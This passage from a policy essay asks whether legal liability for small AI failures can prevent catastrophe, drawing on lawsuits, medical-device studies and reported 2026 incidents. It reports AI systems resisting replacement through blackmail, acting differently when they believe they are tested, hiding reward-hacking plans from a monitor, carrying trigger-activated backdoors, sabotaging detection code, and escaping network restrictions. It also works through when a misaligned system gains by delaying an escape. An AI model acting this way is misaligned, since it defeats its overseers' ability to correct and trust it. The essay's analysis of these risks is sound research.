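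Besides the clinical trial in case D, Weil gives the example of a failed takeover. An AI system scams people on the internet to gather resources, and perhaps seizes control of the server it runs on, before someone shuts it down. The people it scammed can sue. The system may have been incapable of a takeover, or it may have been capable and its operators got lucky. Its developer might reasonably have put the risk of catastrophe at one in a hundred or one in a million, and Weil would have the developer pay for that risk.

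An ambitious system that is good at judging its chances might never make such an attempt. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn". A weak system with aims its developers would dislike has a reason to behave well, because otherwise they would retrain it or shut it down. That reason disappears once they can no longer stop it.

Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of escaping human control if it tries today and would have a 60 percent chance in two years. Even if there is a 30 percent chance that its developer retrains or replaces it before then, waiting gives it a 42 percent chance of escaping. A system that reasoned this way would behave well for two years, and nobody would have grounds to sue during that time.

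But developers replace their models often, which makes waiting riskier for the system. If the chance of replacement within two years were 98 percent, waiting would give the system only a 1.2 percent chance of escaping, and it would do better to try now. Weil, citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, similarly argues that further training may change the goals of a system that waits, so the system may act before it is ready and fail in public. Getting caught may not matter to other systems' goals. In case D, the system's goal might be only to get the results of its trial, which it would have by the time anyone noticed.

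Weil concedes that some kinds of catastrophe may give no warning. He told Filan that he did not know how likely different sizes of failure were. If experts could tell beforehand that near misses were unlikely, he said, governments would need other policies. He also suggested that even if one system would never fail visibly, a slightly different version probably would. A developer cannot tell which version it has built, so it would still have some reason to be careful. Weil wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect warnings to be rare, though he gave no strong reason to expect them to be common.

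In later experiments, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. This is some evidence for Weil's argument, because the model misbehaved even though it was far too weak to take over anything.

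The researchers also ran a version in which the model had to consider whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. The model may have treated the tests as a game, so this does not prove that it was hiding anything. But a developer who saw only the second group of runs would have badly underestimated the problem.

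Jan Betley and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time; for example, it said that AI should enslave humans. So a narrow fault can come with broader ones that are easy to spot. But when the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a particular phrase, the disturbing answers appeared mostly when that phrase was present, so anyone who did not know the phrase would have thought the model was fine.

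The incidents of 2026 mostly support Weil's view. OpenAI's agents were getting around their network restrictions well before they attacked Hugging Face, and the unauthorised actions in Britain's cybersecurity challenge were also discovered. These systems either hid their actions poorly or did not try to hide them. However, a list of incidents includes only systems that somebody caught, so it cannot show how many others are behaving well for now.

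Small failures therefore seem likely to precede a catastrophe as long as AI systems are bad at recognising when they can misbehave without being caught. Developers are likely to improve this skill without meaning to, because it depends on the same understanding of people and circumstances that makes a system useful. The threat of lawsuits would then be weakest for the most capable systems.

### Does fixing the small failure fix the large one?

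If small failures do come first and companies expect to pay heavily for them, they will try to prevent such failures. But the cheapest way to do so may leave the underlying fault in place, as when the company in case D phones volunteers to catch the system's lies. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

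Something like this has happened in training. In a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote its plan in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed such a plan. With enough of this training, it went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A company that judged its progress by how often the second model detected a plan to cheat would have thought the problem was going away.

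Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained models to follow written principles against deception. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about it, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3. But the trained models also said more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

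Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more encouraging result. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating largely prevented the sabotage too.

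So it matters which repair a company chooses. If a developer is sued over a model that cheats, changing the training that rewarded cheating would probably reduce more serious risks as well, while training the model to be more polite might reduce only the complaints. The politeness training may cost less and look just as good to a jury.

Weil's formula for punitive damages is meant to account for this by setting the highest damages for the kinds of failure whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But a jury would have to identify those kinds of failure, which even researchers with full access to a model cannot always do.

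Better containment falls somewhere in between. It doesn't change the agents' aims, and it protects less as they get better at defeating barriers.

Superficial repairs also remove warnings, because a developer that stops small failures without fixing the underlying fault leaves itself, its insurer and the public with less evidence of danger. Strong liability for small failures could therefore make a large failure more likely to come without a smaller one first.

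### Do courts act in time?

Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. They add that most claims with a good chance of success settle first, so judges seldom decide how the law applies. Galasso and Luo (2024) found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that large groups of lawsuits over medical devices last about seven years on average. An AI developer may replace its best model a dozen times in that period.

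The prospect of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before any judgment, since years of litigation are unpleasant even for a defendant that wins. But companies are hard to deter with a rule that no court has adopted. Weil therefore wants legislators to announce strict liability and the new kind of punitive damages in advance, rather than leave judges to develop them case by case.

Delay can make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection". Suppose a company worth $10 billion has caused an accident and expects a judgment of $15 billion. It could rush out a new model that has a 20 percent chance of earning $30 billion and an 80 percent chance of losing everything the company has. Without the pending judgment, the owners would refuse the gamble because it loses $2 billion on average. With the judgment, they will be left with nothing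 unless they gamble and win, in which case they keep $25 billion. Other people would bear any further danger from the new model.

### One decision to deploy early

Suppose a company can deploy a system now or spend six more months testing it. Deploying now is worth $5 billion to it. There is a 50 percent chance of an incident that somebody can sue over, half of such suits succeed, and the award is $500 million. The company's expected cost is a quarter of $500 million, or $125 million, which is far less than $5 billion, so it deploys.

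The award would have to exceed $20 billion to make waiting worthwhile, even if six months of testing would remove the danger completely. If testing cut the chance of an incident from 50 percent to 10 percent, the award would have to exceed $25 billion. Making lawsuits easier to win would not be enough, because even if an incident and a verdict were both certain, the company would expect to pay $500 million, a tenth of what it gains by not waiting. At the original odds, if the company pays the award seven years later and discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, its expected cost today is only about $64 million.

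Weil's punitive damages would make a larger difference. In his version of the clinical trial, the jury finds that deployment carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. He would add that expected loss of $2 billion to the award, and the company above would then expect to pay about $500 million. If the court also multiplied the $2 billion by four, to make up for the chance that no incident occurs or the suit fails, the company would expect to pay the full $2 billion but would still deploy.

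Weil might not object, because he wants liability to put a price on danger and let the company decide whether the benefits are worth it. He told Filan that a developer should wait six months for better safety tools if deploying now carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Pricing that risk at $80 billion would persuade the company to wait. But for the company to expect to pay $80 billion, a court would have to award $320 billion, which no developer could pay and current constitutional law would not allow.

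Leaving the decision to the company is a problem because its $5 billion gain from deploying early may be far larger than society's gain. Trout describes frontier AI as an existential race for market share, and much of the reward for being early comes from taking customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor. If $4.5 billion of the company's gain comes from competitors, society gains only $500 million from a deployment that causes $2 billion in expected harm. The company would still deploy even if it had to pay that $2 billion.

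The same point suggests a way to make the company wait without raising its expected cost above the original $125 million. If all its competitors had to wait too, deploying early might be worth only $100 million to it, because customers would have nowhere better to go in the meantime. Lawsuits cannot make all the companies wait, because each one binds only the company being sued.

Legislators could also make executives personally liable. Ramakrishnan suggests considering a law that would make directors and officers pay for certain catastrophes if the company had not hired independent experts to look for such risks, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. A one-in-four chance of losing a personal fortune would probably deter an executive more than a one-in-four chance that the company loses a week's revenue. But this liability would apply only after a catastrophe, so it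 would do little to prevent one that left no working courts.

### What researchers have measured in other industries

Nobody has measured how liability affects AI deployments. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare products or places that faced more liability with similar ones that faced less.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines a rise in liability caused by a bankruptcy. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants caused widespread problems. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had much more money. Suppliers of polymers and silicone concluded that implants were not worth the risk, and many stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

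Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by the materials suppliers did not fall. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

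The threat of lawsuits clearly had an effect here, but it blocked heart valves and pacemakers that nobody had complained about. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before accounting for any benefit of having fewer faulty implants. The suppliers gave up very little, since implants made up a small part of their sales. A cloud company might similarly stop renting computers to a risky AI start-up, but an AI developer would find it much harder to give up its main product.

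Galasso and Luo later studied lawsuits against the device makers themselves, following 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While being sued, a company was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Other companies' applications in that category also fell, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the decline did not spread to other kinds of device. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

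This is good evidence that lawsuits can make products safer, but the companies were responding to injuries that had already happened and to faults that engineers could identify. The study also supports the worry about detection. For 20 years, the American regulator kept reports on about 100 device categories out of its public database, and Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public substantially affected how likely lawsuits were.

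Across industries, liability does not seem to discourage innovation much until it becomes very expensive. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies with higher liability costs generally spent more on research, and at average liability costs, liability was associated with a 15 percent increase in research spending relative to sales. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. Because the study compared different companies at one time, other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. Research spending is also not a measure of safety.

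Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied how medical malpractice reforms affected the treatment of elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial increase in deaths or complications. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to provide more care without making patients much better off.

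Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) examined five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 and found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common there than in states without new caps. Galasso and Luo had earlier found that states that reduced doctors' liability also had fewer patents for medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

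Together, these studies make it plausible that liability somewhat reduces common accidents. Hospitals see the same mistakes many times, know roughly what they cost and usually have insurance. A developer considering a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unprecedented disaster has no such experience to learn from.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Developers paused or delayed some of their work in 2026, before any court had ruled against them over rogue agents. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped training its most capable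 models again in late September and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The threat of liability may have contributed to OpenAI's pauses. Fifteen attorneys general had told the company in early August to preserve its records, so its lawyers must have expected legal trouble. But LASST did not sue over the Hugging Face attack until 29 September, after both pauses had begun, and California waited until November.

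OpenAI had more immediate reasons to stop than the prospect of lawsuits. Its agents had attacked another company, and another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, five days before the second pause. Reuters reported that OpenAI had said in early August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety policy. Regulators, customers and the company's own staff were watching. A developer that cannot keep its agents inside a test also has a security problem of its own.

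The public evidence is not enough to separate these causes. Galasso and Luo could compare implants with other devices that did not face the same lawsuits, but in August 2026 the leading developers all faced roughly the same news, officials and technical problems. If a court ever makes internal emails public, they might show what executives were worried about.

Some of the damage to a company's reputation comes from lawsuits, and Ramakrishnan cites research finding that this damage deters companies more than the money they have to pay. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness will look for embarrassing documents and publicise them. If the research is right, the damages calculated above understate how much a lawsuit hurts a company, though one already in the news for hacking may have little reputation left to lose.

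The pauses are also weak evidence that developers will give up a valuable deployment. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so after its own tests had raised concerns, and it could release the model later.

### Safety rules set in advance

In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than regulators about the dangers and the available precautions. They also tend to be cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only after somebody is hurt. Rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or might escape being sued for it.

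AI developers know more than any regulator, which favours lawsuits. But for a catastrophe, both considerations that favour rules are about as strong as they could be. Administrative cost matters less, since there are only a few leading developers to inspect. Shavell thought society should usually combine lawsuits and rules, and few people writing about AI want only one.

They disagree about whether to rely mainly on liability or regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick, because a regulator can require every company, however confident, to take precautions against harms too large for it to pay for. But they add that courts can judge each new situation as it arises, while a rulebook goes out of date, and that the industry would find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than a single agency.

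Weil answers that rules work only when somebody knows what to require. A regulator can write safety rules for a nuclear power station because engineers know how to make one safe. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, and a regulator cannot simply order a company to find out, but the threat of damages gives the company a reason to try. A regulator would also have to decide how strict to be before anything went wrong, whereas jurors would know how the system had failed.

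This argument applies well to making systems honest but poorly to containing them, because the precautions missing in July 2026 were already familiar. Weil's alternative also depends on awards that courts cannot currently make, whereas a legislature could already pass a rule about network connections.

Weil accepts that lawsuits leave some gaps. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then cut corners to stay ahead and injured someone, the victim could not sue Meta. Developers may be unable to protect their models from foreign intelligence services, no matter how much they would owe for a theft, so he proposes that the government help with security. He also sees no easy way to enforce American judgments against developers abroad.

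In 2026, Ramakrishnan was more concerned that liability gives companies a reason not to investigate their own systems. He thinks identifying the dangers may be the most urgent task in governing AI, and that society relies on developers for most of that knowledge. Legislators could increase damages when a developer had failed to look for a harm or disclose it, but he doubts this would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

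Such a rule avoids part of Weil's objection, because a regulator can require tests for dishonesty without knowing how to make a system honest. Writing the rule in terms of particular models could still cause problems. Ball notes that developers change their models almost weekly and that earlier legal thresholds missed a generation of systems that reason step by step. He would regulate the companies instead.

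A duty to investigate would matter most in case A, where nobody can claim damages. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's test results could object before the system went on sale. If the law also required the evaluator's approval for release, the developer could not deploy simply because it expected to earn more than it would have to pay.
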